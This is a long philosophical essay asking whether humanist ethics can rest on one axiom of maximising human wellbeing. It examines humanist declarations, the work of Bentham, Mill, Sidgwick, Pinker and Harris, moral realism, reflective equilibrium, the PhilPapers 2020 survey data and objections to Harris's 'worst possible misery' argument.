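# Can Humanist Ethics Rest on Maximising Human Wellbeing, Without God?

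## What the wellbeing axiom says, and which humanists hold it

Humanism is an outlook that bases ethics on human reason, experience and concern for others, without appeal to the supernatural. Religious critics often ask humanists what morality rests on if no God decides what is right. Some humanists reply that it needs only one starting point, called the wellbeing axiom here, which is that we ought to maximise human wellbeing, and that every other moral claim follows from it. On this view, lying is usually wrong because it usually leaves people worse off, and hospitals and kindness are good because they make lives go better. "Wellbeing" means how well a life goes for the person living it, and many writers call it "flourishing".

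The axiom packs five claims into one sentence, and a person can accept some of them while refusing others.

1. The principle is basic. An axiom justifies other principles in a system, and nothing else in the system justifies it. Someone who thinks we should promote wellbeing because God commands it accepts the principle, but not as an axiom.
2. Wellbeing is the good, the one thing worth having for its own sake. A critic might answer that knowledge, justice or an unspoilt forest has worth even where nobody's life goes better for it.
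3. The wellbeing in question is human. Taken literally, this makes a dog's pain matter only through its effects on people.
4. The thing to do with wellbeing is to maximise it. One could instead want fair shares of it, or enough of it for everyone.
5. We ought to do this. It is a duty, and a person who settles for less has done wrong.

### What humanist organisations have declared

Humanist organisations vote on statements of principle, and two of these are current. The American Humanist Association published one of them, Humanist Manifesto III, in 2003 as a successor to a manifesto of 1933. Formally titled *Humanism and Its Aspirations*, it comes close to naming a foundation for ethics: "Ethical values are derived from human need and interest as tested by experience." Its signatories also "ground values in human welfare" and extend those values "to the global ecosystem and beyond".

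So far this could be the wellbeing axiom in looser words, but the same paragraph also commits humanists to treating each person "as having inherent worth and dignity", and later ones add human rights, civil liberties and a just distribution of resources. Inherent worth is awkward for anyone who wants everything to follow from welfare, because it does not depend on how much welfare results from respecting it. The manifesto uses the verb "maximizes" once, in "Working to benefit society maximizes individual happiness." This is a prediction about what makes people happy, and no duty follows from it. The nearest thing to a social target is a just distribution "so that as many as possible can enjoy a good life", which concerns how many people reach a decent level, whereas a maximiser would look at total wellbeing. The American Humanist Association also presents the whole text as a consensus of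 what humanists do believe, not as something they must believe.

The second statement is Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), which the federation's General Assembly ratified in Glasgow and which replaced the Amsterdam Declaration of 2002. Its first article describes morality as "grounded in the ability of living things to suffer and flourish" and "needing no source outside of humanity". It affirms that every individual has worth and dignity, and a right to the "greatest possible freedom" and the fullest development that other people's rights allow. It also recognises a "duty of care" that covers everyone alive, people not yet born and "all sentient beings", meaning all beings that can feel.

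This declaration is further from the wellbeing axiom than the American one. It uses superlatives only for freedom and development, which it limits by other people's rights. It aims to "enhance" wellbeing or "promote" flourishing rather than maximise them. It also roots morality in the suffering and flourishing of "living things", while the axiom covers only humans.

Humanists also don't agree on one definition of humanism. When it presents the declaration under its other name, *The Amsterdam Declaration 2022*, the federation acknowledges that definitions differ slightly between people and groups. Understanding Humanism's *Definitions of humanism*, a page from the charity Humanists UK, lists several. According to the *Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, moral action aims at "the welfare of humanity", not at doing what God wants. The *Concise Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* instead bases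 humanist ethics on "autonomy and moral equality". Some humanists don't want a single axiom at all, and *With Liberty & Justice for All*, an essay in the American magazine The Humanist, ranks liberty and justice first.

### The writers who come closest

The idea that all of morality follows from one principle of wellbeing came into modern ethics through utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. In his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham judged every action, private or governmental, by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. He held that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. He also treated the principle as an axiom in the sense defined above, because "that which is used to prove every thing else, cannot itself be proved". His test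 in the book is less strict than his reputation suggests, since an action conforms to the principle if it adds more happiness than it takes away, even if another action would produce more.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that actions are right in proportion to how much they promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. His standard was "the greatest amount of happiness altogether", and he wanted to secure happiness for all mankind and, so far as possible, for "the whole sentient creation".

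Among present-day humanists, the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the plainest formulation. In a passage about humanism's competitors in *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) refers to "the idea that morality consists in the maximization of human flourishing". The competitors are theistic morality, which consists in obeying a deity who rewards and punishes, and "romantic heroism", which prizes the purity and greatness of an individual or a nation. Pinker's wording equates morality with maximising flourishing, rather than treating flourishing as one of morality's concerns or its usual result.

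Pinker argues that humanism need not be embarrassed by its overlap with the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, partly because the classical utilitarians made winning arguments against slavery, sadistic punishment, cruelty to animals, the criminalisation of homosexuality and the subordination of women. That record is good evidence that asking who suffers is useful, but weaker evidence for maximising wellbeing, since many people opposed slavery on religious grounds or in the name of natural rights, without trying to maximise happiness.

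Pinker's other statements are also softer than the equation. In *Knowledge has enhanced human flourishing*, a speech of September 2017 to the Freedom From Religion Foundation, an American association of nonbelievers, Pinker described humanism as holding that morality's final aim is less suffering and more flourishing for "humans (and other sentient beings)", which includes animals. Pinker also spoke of "maximizing" a list of goods: life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship and social connectedness. Maximising all eight at once requires a way to weigh them against each other, and Pinker offers none. Pinker also praised declarations of rights as red lines that governments may not cross, which a strict maximiser can defend only as a policy that works out best in the long run.

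The other obvious candidate is the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, who in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) called maximising the wellbeing of conscious creatures "the only thing we can reasonably value" and argued that "good" should mean whatever supports wellbeing. Yet in *Facts & Values* (2024) he concedes that our general approach to morality does not require us to maximise global wellbeing, and he tends to decline the label "utilitarian".

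None of these writers holds exactly the wellbeing axiom. Mill, Pinker and Harris all extend moral concern beyond human beings, and Harris does not require anyone to maximise wellbeing. The axiom is a simplification that a humanist might well offer when asked for a foundation in one sentence. It is still worth examining, because each of its five parts has serious defenders and because a one-sentence foundation, if it held, would answer the religious critic outright.

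### Value, duty, and what makes a moral claim true

Whether the wellbeing axiom holds depends partly on the distinction between moral value and moral duty, which people blur in everyday talk. Moral value concerns what is good or bad, while moral duty concerns what someone is required or forbidden to do. If a rich stranger paid off your neighbour's mortgage, that would be good, but the stranger has no duty to do it. If you have borrowed your neighbour's ladder, you have a duty to return it, even if it would be just as useful in your shed. The axiom makes claims about both what is good and what we must do about it.

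Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. To a realist, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does, and it is true if the facts are as claimed. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, adds that an action does not become right because everyone agrees that it is, just as a bomb does not become safe because everyone agrees that it is.

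Realism has two kinds of opponent. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims report facts, and typically hold that a person who calls theft wrong is expressing an attitude to theft. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to report facts, but that none of these claims is true, much as no astrological claim about our characters is true. Accepting the wellbeing axiom does not by itself commit a humanist to either side. A realist humanist will regard it as a discovered truth. A non-cognitivist humanist can adopt it as a commitment and live by it just as seriously, but will find it harder to explain why somebody else's contrary commitment is mistaken rather than merely unwelcome.

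It also matters whether we are asking what makes a moral claim true, how we know it, or what its words mean. Philosophers call the first of these grounding. The liquid in a glass is water because it is H2O, but we know that it is water by looking and tasting, or because it came from the tap. And people understood the word "water" for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen, which is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a competent speaker can sensibly wonder whether water really is H2O. Similarly, a child may learn from a parent that it is wrong to torment the cat, and may use the word "wrong" correctly, without knowing what makes it wrong.

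The first article of the 2022 declaration carefully separates three claims about morality. Humanists International describes morality as grounded in the capacity to suffer and flourish, as "motivated by the benefits of helping and not harming", and as "enabled by reason and compassion". The first phrase concerns what makes moral claims true, the second why people act on them, and the third how people come to know and follow them. A Christian could easily accept the second and third, so the disagreement is about what grounds morality.

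Theists who argue from morality to God mostly agree that the dispute is about what makes values and duties objective. William Lane Craig, an American philosopher, is probably the best-known living defender of such an argument. Craig's *Keeping Moral Epistemology and Moral Ontology Distinct* explains that the claim that values and duties are rooted in God concerns their objective status, not the meaning of moral sentences or our knowledge of moral principles. Christian Cadre's *Distinguishing between moral ontology and moral epistemology* (2012) reprints an answer in which Craig concludes that we need not believe in God, or know that God exists, to recognise our moral duties. Whether unbelievers behave well is therefore a separate question. Atheists might be the kindest people alive and still have no good account of why kindness is required of them, and the wellbeing axiom could be true even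 if they behaved worse than average.

### Three readings of the axiom

The claim that morality is about wellbeing can be read in three ways. On the weak reading, the effect of a choice on someone's wellbeing always has some moral weight. On the middle reading, only wellbeing matters in itself, and everything else, including honesty, rights and justice, matters because of its effect on wellbeing. On the strong reading, we are always morally required to maximise wellbeing. The wellbeing axiom takes the strong reading and adds that the wellbeing is human and that nothing more basic supports the principle.

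An example from Harris shows how the weak, middle and strong readings differ. Harris buys a birthday present for a daughter, knowing that the money could do far more for another little girl in desperate need. Someone who holds only the weak reading agrees that the other girl's suffering counts, but can add that a parent owes a child something special and that this bond matters in itself. On the middle reading, the bond matters only through its effects on people's lives, so sending the money elsewhere would be better if it would do more good there. But this only ranks the outcomes, and does not make buying the present wrong. On the strong reading, buying the present is wrong, unless a world of parents who bought no presents would be worse off overall. Harris accepts the middle reading without the strong one, buying the present while maintaining that a world with more wellbeing would be better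 "by the only definition of 'better' that makes any sense".

Nearly everybody accepts the weak reading, including most religious believers, and it is all that the two humanist declarations clearly assert. A humanist who takes "inherent worth" as only a manner of speaking could interpret the American phrase about grounding values in human welfare as the middle reading. That reading is already contentious. A review of *The Moral Landscape* in Philosophy Now calls the book's vision striking and plausible, but objects that making morality exclusively a matter of wellbeing is "a strong claim".

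The three readings share a vocabulary, so it is easy to argue for one and conclude another. Pinker's book uses the wording of the strong reading when it equates morality with maximisation. Its closing lines, which Bownds (2018) reproduces in *Pinker on humanism and human flourishing*, make a much weaker claim. Pinker writes there that the story of human progress requires only a handful of convictions: that life is better than death, health than sickness, abundance than want, freedom than coercion, happiness than suffering, and knowledge than superstition and ignorance. A Catholic bishop could accept that list, though he might object to the word "superstition". The list includes no rule for cases where freedom and happiness conflict, and no instruction to maximise.

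## Why an ethics might need a first principle, and how one can be defended without proof

Suppose a nurse tells a patient the truth about a bad diagnosis, and a colleague asks why. The nurse answers that patients ought to know what is wrong with them, because otherwise they can't make sensible plans. Asked why that matters, the nurse says that their lives will go worse if they can't. If the colleague keeps asking, the reasons can go on for ever, each resting on a further one. They can go in a circle, so that the nurse ends up citing the patient's need to know in its own defence. Or they can stop at a claim for which the nurse has no further reason.

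Any reason given for a moral claim can be met with a request for a further reason. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons, and it arises for physics and arithmetic as much as for ethics. Every response to it has a drawback. Nobody can finish an endless chain of reasons, a circular argument persuades only people who already accept part of it, and a stopping point can look like dogma. An axiom is a stopping point. Theists' reasons also stop somewhere, usually at God. A humanist who takes wellbeing as an axiom holds that there is no further reason behind "because people's lives go better".

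Bentham held that his first principle could not be proved, since a chain of proofs has to begin somewhere. Mill agreed that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way, which is to show that it leads to something else we already accept as good. He gave the example of medicine, which we can show is good because it leads to health, but we can't show in the same way that health is good.

Mill thought that some considerations could persuade a reasonable person to accept the principle. He argued that each person desires their own happiness, that each person's happiness is therefore a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the most careful Victorian defence of utilitarianism, Henry Sidgwick identified a gap in this argument. If ten people each desire their own happiness, none of those ten desires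 is for the happiness of all ten, so the argument gives none of them a reason to aim at the general happiness. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians need a further, self-evident principle that requires each person to care about everyone's good.

### Why have only one?

An ethics could rest on several basic principles instead of one. A person could hold that lying, breaking promises and injuring people are each wrong, without deriving these rules from anything deeper. Mill objected that such rules conflict. For example, a doctor may have promised confidentiality to a patient whose infection endangers his wife. One rule requires the doctor to keep quiet and another requires a warning, and a list of rules doesn't settle which matters more. Someone who accepts the wellbeing axiom at least knows to ask which course leaves people better off, counting the future patients who will avoid doctors if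 doctors break confidentiality.

A single principle also makes it harder to invent exceptions for oneself. With a dozen independent rules, a man who wants to break a promise can usually find another rule to justify it, such as a duty to his family or his health. He has fewer excuses if he must show that breaking the promise does more good than keeping it, counting the other person's loss as fully as his own gain.

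These arguments have limits. Mill allowed that a fixed order of precedence among several principles would also settle conflicts. A self-serving person can bend a forecast of consequences just as they can bend a rule, and perhaps more easily, since nobody can check the forecast in advance. Neither argument favours wellbeing in particular, because "Always do what the king wants" would also settle conflicts and rule out private exceptions.

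### Three complaints in one word

Critics often call the wellbeing axiom arbitrary, and they may mean any of three things. They may mean that no reason favours it over its rivals, just as no reason favours the pupil a teacher picks with closed eyes. They may mean that nothing deeper explains it. Or they may mean that it depends on someone's will, as the rule about which side of the road to drive on depends on a legislature.

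The wellbeing axiom has no deeper explanation, since a principle that had one would not be an axiom. But any chain of reasons that ends must end at something unexplained, so this is not a special objection to humanists. It also doesn't mean that nobody has a reason to believe the axiom, because someone can have grounds to accept a claim without being able to explain why it is true. A physicist, for example, may have excellent measurements of the electron's charge but be unable to explain why it has that value.

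Sidgwick's *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879) describes how someone could have grounds for accepting a first principle. Drawing on Aristotle, he distinguishes what comes first in logic from what comes first in a particular person's mind. A principle that needs no support from any other may still be unfamiliar to someone, and reasoning can then connect it to what that person already believes. Someone who is sure only that it is wrong to torment a cat and to leave a child in a burning house might ask what these have in common and arrive at a general principle about suffering.

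Humanists who are moral realists think the axiom doesn't depend on anyone's will, while those who are non-cognitivists think it depends on people's attitudes. Even on the non-cognitivist view, few people could drop their deepest commitments by deciding to.

The most damaging objection to the axiom is that there is no reason to choose it over its rivals. A critic can ask why we should maximise wellbeing rather than share it fairly, and why we should count human wellbeing rather than that of every creature that can suffer. A humanist can't dismiss these questions by replying that all reasons stop somewhere, because the critic is asking why they should stop at this axiom.

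### Sidgwick's tests and axioms

Sidgwick proposed a way to tell a genuine stopping point from a mere prejudice. A proposition that seems self-evident has the highest certainty we can get if it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with everything else that we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people, whom we have no more reason to suspect of error than ourselves, do not deny it.

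Sidgwick insisted on reflection because we easily mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for insight. He gave the example of etiquette. People often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although the only authority on politeness is the custom of polite society. He also required agreement, on the grounds that truth is the same for all minds. If two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person with no more reason to suspect the other's judgement than their own has to suspend confidence for the time being.

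Sidgwick thought that most ordinary moral rules fail these tests. Nearly everyone accepts "keep your promises" while it stays vague. But when we ask whether the rule covers a promise obtained by fraud, or a promise that would now harm the recipient if kept, either we disagree or we have to add so many qualifications that the rule no longer seems self-evident.

Sidgwick thought that some principles of a more abstract kind did pass. His axiom of justice is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. There must be a difference in their natures or circumstances that gives a reasonable ground for the different treatment. His axiom of prudence gives the future the same weight as the present, so nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later, after allowing for the future's uncertainty.

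Sidgwick derived the axiom of benevolence from two premises. The first is that the good of any individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result in one case than the other. The second is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as it is attainable, and not only at some part of it. He concluded that we must regard another person's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less able to know it or bring it about. Benevolence treats different people's lives as parts of a whole, in the same way that prudence treats the moments of one life. Sidgwick found these principles as evident as the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes.

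Sidgwick's axioms don't mention happiness, and he argued separately that the good consists in it. He also conceded that the axioms are too abstract to apply directly to particular cases, and he never reconciled benevolence with self-interest.

Sidgwick's axioms may also fail his own test of agreement, a problem Shaver raises in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism*. An egoist, who thinks that each person should pursue only their own good, seems bound to deny benevolence. If benevolence leaves room for no other duty, a believer in ordinary morality seems bound to deny it too, because they think that a promise or a debt of gratitude can also be a reason to favour one person over another. Shaver's solution is to read each axiom as stating one duty that we have once we take up the point of view of the universe, without excluding other duties.

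On that reading, egoists and ordinary moralists can agree to the axioms. But the axioms then don't establish consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine which acts are right. Sidgwick would need separate arguments against every other duty, and Shaver does not find those arguments wholly successful. So egoists and ordinary moralists can agree only to a version of benevolence too weak to require always maximising the good.

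### The wellbeing axiom under the four tests

"We ought to maximise human wellbeing" is short but imprecise. Wellbeing might consist in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. "Maximise" might refer to total or average wellbeing, and a larger population can raise the total while lowering the average. "Human" leaves it unclear whether people who may never exist should count. A defender can and should stipulate what each term means, but each stipulation will lose some supporters, as "keep your promises" did when Sidgwick tried to make it exact.

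Some parts of the axiom are more secure on reflection than others. It seems as certain as anything in ethics that, other things being equal, it is bad for someone to be in agony. The duty to maximise is less certain. In Harris's birthday-present case, a parent might conclude after much thought that the money ought to go to the girl in desperate need, but is unlikely to find this as evident as a simple sum.

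"Human" is the hardest part of the principle to defend. Under Sidgwick's axiom of justice, treating two beings differently requires a reasonable ground, and it is hard to see why species alone would be one when a dog and a child are both in pain. Sidgwick himself wrote of the goods of all "human---or sentient---existences".

An ethics with only one axiom can't contain two that clash, which looks like a strength, but humanists usually have other convictions that seem just as evident to them. Humanist Manifesto III affirms the inherent worth of each person alongside human welfare. If killing one innocent person would save five, a maximiser has to count the four extra lives in favour of killing, while someone who takes inherent worth literally may refuse to count them that way. Sidgwick regarded such a conflict as proof that at least one of the principles needs qualifying. A maximiser can reply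 that inherent worth is only a useful rule derived from wellbeing. That restores consistency, but the maximiser still has to argue why worth should give way to wellbeing and not the reverse.

The PhilPapers survey of 2020 provides evidence relevant to the test of agreement that Sidgwick did not have. It collected the views of 1,785 academic philosophers, just under a quarter of those invited. The table gives some of the answers from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The percentages include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and respondents could endorse more than one.

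| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism correct? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 1,719 |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 1,741 |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to his death to save five others? | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 1,740 |
| Does morality rest on general principles? | Yes (generalism) 55%, no (particularism) 34% | 984 |
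| What is wellbeing? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasure or good experience 13% | 967 |
| Should environmental ethics centre on humans? | No 51%, yes 42% | 890 |

Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do, and deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

Most of these philosophers believe that there are moral truths, so they disagree largely about what those truths are. In the same survey, 67% favoured atheism. Both groups are so large that at least a quarter of all respondents must combine atheism with moral realism, as many humanists want to do.

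The figures show much less support for the wellbeing axiom. Anyone who accepts it is a consequentialist, and only 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, or 21% excluding those who also endorsed a rival approach. Support for the axiom is surely lower still, because some consequentialists value things besides wellbeing and many count the wellbeing of animals as well as humans.

A defender can fairly answer that virtue ethics and deontology also lack a majority, and that a minority of philosophers may be right. Sidgwick's conditions are for the highest certainty, so a principle can fail them and still be true. But a humanist who knows these figures shouldn't present the axiom to a religious critic as something every competent person sees at once.

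### Does science rest on values in the same way?

Sam Harris defends his starting point differently, arguing that respectable sciences also have unproved starting points. In August 2013 he offered $2,000 for the best attempt to refute the central argument of *The Moral Landscape* in under 1,000 words, and $20,000 if an essay changed his mind. The philosopher Russell Blackford judged more than 400 entries and chose one by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. Harris published Born's essay and Blackford's report in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014).

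Harris compares a science of morality with science in general and medicine in particular. Nobody can prove by experiment that we should respect evidence and logical consistency, because the proof would have to rely on evidence and logic. Medicine is based on the assumption that health is worth having. If these assumptions don't discredit physics or medicine, Harris sees no reason why a science of morality shouldn't start from the assumption that wellbeing is valuable.

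Born agreed that science presupposes values, but argued that Harris's assumption is of a different kind. The epistemic axioms of science, which concern what we should believe, require researchers to prefer theories that are consistent and fit the evidence, but don't determine which theories those will be. An astronomer who respects evidence could have found either the earth or the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. But Harris's moral axioms assume from the start that only wellbeing has value in itself and that we ought to maximise it, and these are among the main things that an inquiry into morality is supposed to establish.

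Born replied that we can hardly conceive of medicine without the aim of promoting health. But we can easily conceive of an inquiry into morality that doesn't assume wellbeing is the highest good, because serious rival theories already exist.

In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) replied that no branch of science can justify its own intellectual tools, so Born was holding morality to a standard that physics also fails to meet. He argued that epistemic axioms do more than guide inquiry, because they determine what we find reasonable at every stage. He also denied that his view fixes its results in advance. He pictures the range of possible experience as a "moral landscape" in which height represents wellbeing, and he expects it to have countless peaks, many of them stranger than he can imagine. He added that morality without a concern for wellbeing is as inconceivable as medicine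 without a concern for health.

Harris is right about proof. The regress of reasons affects every subject, and it would be unfair to demand that a first principle in ethics justify itself when the principles of logic can't. But Born's main objection was about rival theories, and the many peaks in Harris's landscape don't answer it. They leave open which kinds of life go best, but Harris still assumes that height on the landscape, which stands for wellbeing, measures everything that matters. Once an inquiry has built in that assumption, no discovery about brains or societies could count against it. The wellbeing axiom differs from logic in this respect, because a deontologist can reject it and still state and argue for a competing theory, whereas somebody who gave up consistency altogether could not even state one.

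The comparison with medicine also supports a weaker claim than Harris needs. Doctors assume that health is worth promoting, but not that it is the only thing worth having or that they must always maximise it. A good doctor lets a competent adult refuse treatment. The matching assumption in ethics would be that wellbeing matters. This is the weak reading of the axiom, and Born had no need to deny it. Blackford's report raised a related doubt about whether agreeing that universal misery is bad commits anyone to maximising wellbeing.

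In the same reply, Harris does argue against the rivals, contending that nobody can coherently care about anything that makes no difference to anyone's experience. Born was asking for this kind of support, and if the argument succeeds, the axiom is not arbitrary in the damaging sense. But the argument is philosophical, and the fact that physicists also take some things for granted does not support it.

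### Reflective equilibrium

A humanist could instead defend the principle by how well it fits our other moral beliefs, without claiming that it is self-evident. The American philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. We begin with confident judgements about cases, such as that slavery is unjust, and with general principles that seem to explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to trust, and we continue until they all fit together. Any belief can be revised. As a response to the regress, this is a version of the circle, but a large one in which each belief supports others, much as the answers in a crossword do.

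Making our moral beliefs coherent might only tidy up the prejudices we started with. Sidgwick wanted philosophers to tell people "what they ought to think, rather than what they do think". Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, two present-day utilitarians who build on his work, raise a similar worry. Different societies might each reach a coherent set of moral beliefs, and coherence alone would give them no way to settle their disputes. *15 Years On*, van der Merwe's (2025) retrospective on Harris's book, sets out this worry.

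Defenders of the method answer that it has two forms. Narrow equilibrium fits judgements about cases to moral principles. Wide equilibrium also takes in everything else relevant, including psychology, social theory and rival moral theories, which gives people grounds for criticising the beliefs they grew up with. De Lazari-Radek and Singer doubt whether such a wide equilibrium still differs from other ways of justifying a theory, including starting from foundations. Van der Merwe sides with them and suggests that Sidgwick's axioms may be the best grounding we can hope for, while granting that every complete moral theory has trouble grounding itself.

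The point about rival coherent systems is fair, but it also applies to axioms. Careful people find different principles self-evident, and appealing to self-evidence settles their dispute no better than appealing to coherence. Wide equilibrium also still differs from a system of axioms, because a firm enough judgement about a case can overturn any of its principles, however basic.

The wellbeing principle has a lot in its favour under this method. It explains why lying, theft and cruelty are usually wrong, and why we should abandon a rule that does nothing except make people miserable. But its results can also count against it. Pushing the man off the footbridge would save four more lives than it takes, yet most of the philosophers in the survey would not do it. Someone who held the wellbeing principle as an axiom would have to set that judgement aside, unless pushing would do more harm in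 the long run. In reflective equilibrium, the judgement is evidence. We might decide that it is a mistake, or keep it and conclude that we should promote wellbeing only within limits.

The weak reading, that wellbeing always has some moral weight, would survive almost any such process. The middle and strong readings would have to be weighed against the view that fairness, knowledge or rights matter in themselves.

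A humanist who takes this route can still hold that wellbeing is fundamental. Reflective equilibrium concerns what justifies us in believing a principle, and leaves open what grounds the principle itself. Our judgements about slavery and torture could be the evidence for a wellbeing principle that explains why both are wrong. But this humanist can no longer dismiss a counterexample because it conflicts with the principle, since the case for the principle now depends partly on how it handles counterexamples.

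## The argument that wellbeing is what "good" comes to

Harris's main argument for treating wellbeing as the good starts from an imagined universe in which everyone suffers as much as possible. He gave a short version in *Is the Foundation of Morality Natural or Supernatural?* (2011), a public debate with William Lane Craig at the University of Notre Dame. The argument has six steps, and some have much better support than others.

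1. A universe containing only rocks has no happiness or suffering in it, and therefore no good or evil. Harris offers no argument for this beyond asking us to picture such a universe.
2. So a change can matter only if it matters, at least potentially, to some conscious being. Here Harris generalises from the rocks, and elsewhere he argues for the point separately.
3. Suppose every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. This "worst possible misery for everyone" is bad, if anything is. Harris assumes this, and tells his audience that it is the only assumption they have to make.
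4. Every other possible state of the universe is better than that one. Harris thinks that anyone who accepts that the worst misery is bad has already admitted this.
5. Experience depends on the laws of nature, so some ways of moving away from the worst misery will work and others will fail, whatever anyone believes about them. Harris argues for this on the grounds that minds are natural phenomena.
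6. Questions about good and evil are therefore questions about the wellbeing of conscious creatures. This is the conclusion, but it needs one more assumption, which is that nothing except wellbeing counts.

Few people will dispute that the worst possible misery is bad. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (2011), Harris quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks that a world of maximal misery would obviously be worse than a world where everyone was happy. Nagel adds that this "is not true by definition", and compares it to the fact that elephants are larger than mice. He thinks some things are just true, without anything further making them so, and that "happiness is better than misery" may be one of them. This makes the claim a strong candidate for an axiom of humanist ethics.

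The claim about the rocks is less secure. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Anyone who agrees will reject Harris's argument at the start. But it is hard to share Moore's judgement without imagining oneself looking at the beautiful world, and Moore later doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it included some feeling.

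### Two senses of "objective"

In *Facts & Values* (2024), Harris argues that values can be objective even though they depend on experience. He uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle, in which something is ontologically subjective if it exists only in somebody's experience, and an inquiry is epistemologically objective if it follows evidence and argument without bias. A toothache is ontologically subjective, because it can't exist without somebody to feel it. It is still a fact that a particular patient has a toothache, and a dentist who denies it is wrong. Harris thinks people can be right or wrong about morality in the same way, even though it is not "out there among the atoms".

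Craig used "objective" differently in the debate, to mean valid and binding whatever people think. He granted that science can study pain, but asked whether the wrongness of an act would also be only a subjective fact, so that calling it wrong would express only an opinion. That doesn't follow, because facts about suffering depend on minds but not on opinions. A toothache, for example, still hurts when everyone else denies it.

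However, Harris's distinction is not enough to support his argument, because it protects only claims about how much people suffer and what would relieve their suffering. Somebody who accepts all those claims can still ask why suffering is bad, or whether anything else is.

### From "misery is bad" to "only misery is bad"

Warren, in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, argues against Harris with a story about a driver who takes a car to a garage because the oil needs changing, the wheels are out of line and the radio is dead. The mechanic sprays the engine with rust-proofer. He explains that a completely rusted car is the worst possible car and that any rust makes a car worse, so car repair is a matter of fighting rust. Even if he is right about the worst possible car, other things can go wrong with a car. In the same way, universal agony might be the worst possible situation even if injustice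 and deceit are also bad in themselves.

The example of universal agony is also a poor test of which theory is right. People in the greatest possible agony presumably have no friendships, learn nothing and can't run their own lives. Anyone who thinks that friendship, knowledge or freedom is good in itself will condemn that universe as firmly as Harris does. To test the theories, we need cases in which wellbeing conflicts with some other apparent good.

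Harris does argue for the missing assumption. He imagines a box containing everything that could never affect any conscious being's experience, in this life or another. He thinks these would be the least valuable things in the universe, because nobody could care about them, and that anyone who claimed to would be pretending, like someone who claims to believe that two and two make five.

Even if the box contains nothing of value, it follows only that whatever has value must be able to affect experience, not that its value is the amount of wellbeing it adds. Music that nobody could hear would be worthless as music, but loudness is not the measure of good music. Similarly, the same total happiness could be divided between two sisters fairly or unfairly. Both divisions affect what the sisters experience, so neither belongs in the box, but we can still think the fair one is better.

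Harris has another reply to people who worry that wellbeing leaves something out. He imagines a happy and creative civilisation in which a few people have desires that conflict with it, such as a dictator whose cognac tastes less sweet unless millions are starving outside. Scientists then painlessly alter everyone's brain so that they can all enjoy this world. Harris says that anyone who had cared about something incompatible with this peak of flourishing would then recognise their mistake, because they hadn't known what they were missing.

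This is persuasive about the dictator, but the same method would justify almost anything. If scientists altered our brains so that we loved obedience, we would also be convinced that we had been wrong to want freedom. Our later approval is evidence only if the alteration improved our judgement, and we can't tell whether it did without already having some view of what is worth caring about.

### Mill's proof

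Mill tried to argue for what Harris assumes, that happiness is the only thing good for its own sake. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he says that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he argues, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires their own happiness, he concludes that the general happiness is desirable.

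Mill knew that this would establish only that happiness is one good among others. People also seem to want virtue, money and fame for their own sakes. He replied that these things start as means to happiness and, through long association with it, become parts of it. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but a miser comes to want the money itself and is miserable without it. In the same way, a person who loves virtue for its own sake has made it a part of their happiness. Mill concluded that people desire things only as parts of happiness or as means to it, so happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

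Critics have attacked two steps in particular. The first is the step from "desired" to "desirable". "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means worth desiring. People desire cigarettes and revenge, and that doesn't show that either is worth having. The other weak step is from each person's happiness to the general happiness, where Sidgwick found his gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* defends Mill on both points. Mill called desire evidence of what is desirable, and evidence can mislead. Our desires often reflect judgements about what is worthwhile, so the desires that survive careful thought may be our best test of what is desirable, even though some turn out to be mistaken. It is hard to think of a better test, since an argument that pleasure was good would do little to persuade creatures who had never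 wanted any.

The encyclopedia suggests that Mill was contrasting two points of view when he moved from each person's happiness to the general happiness. A person looking after their own interests aims at their own happiness, but morality is impartial, so from the moral point of view the proper aim is happiness as such, whoever has it. Mill gave a simpler explanation in a letter of 1868, saying he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good.

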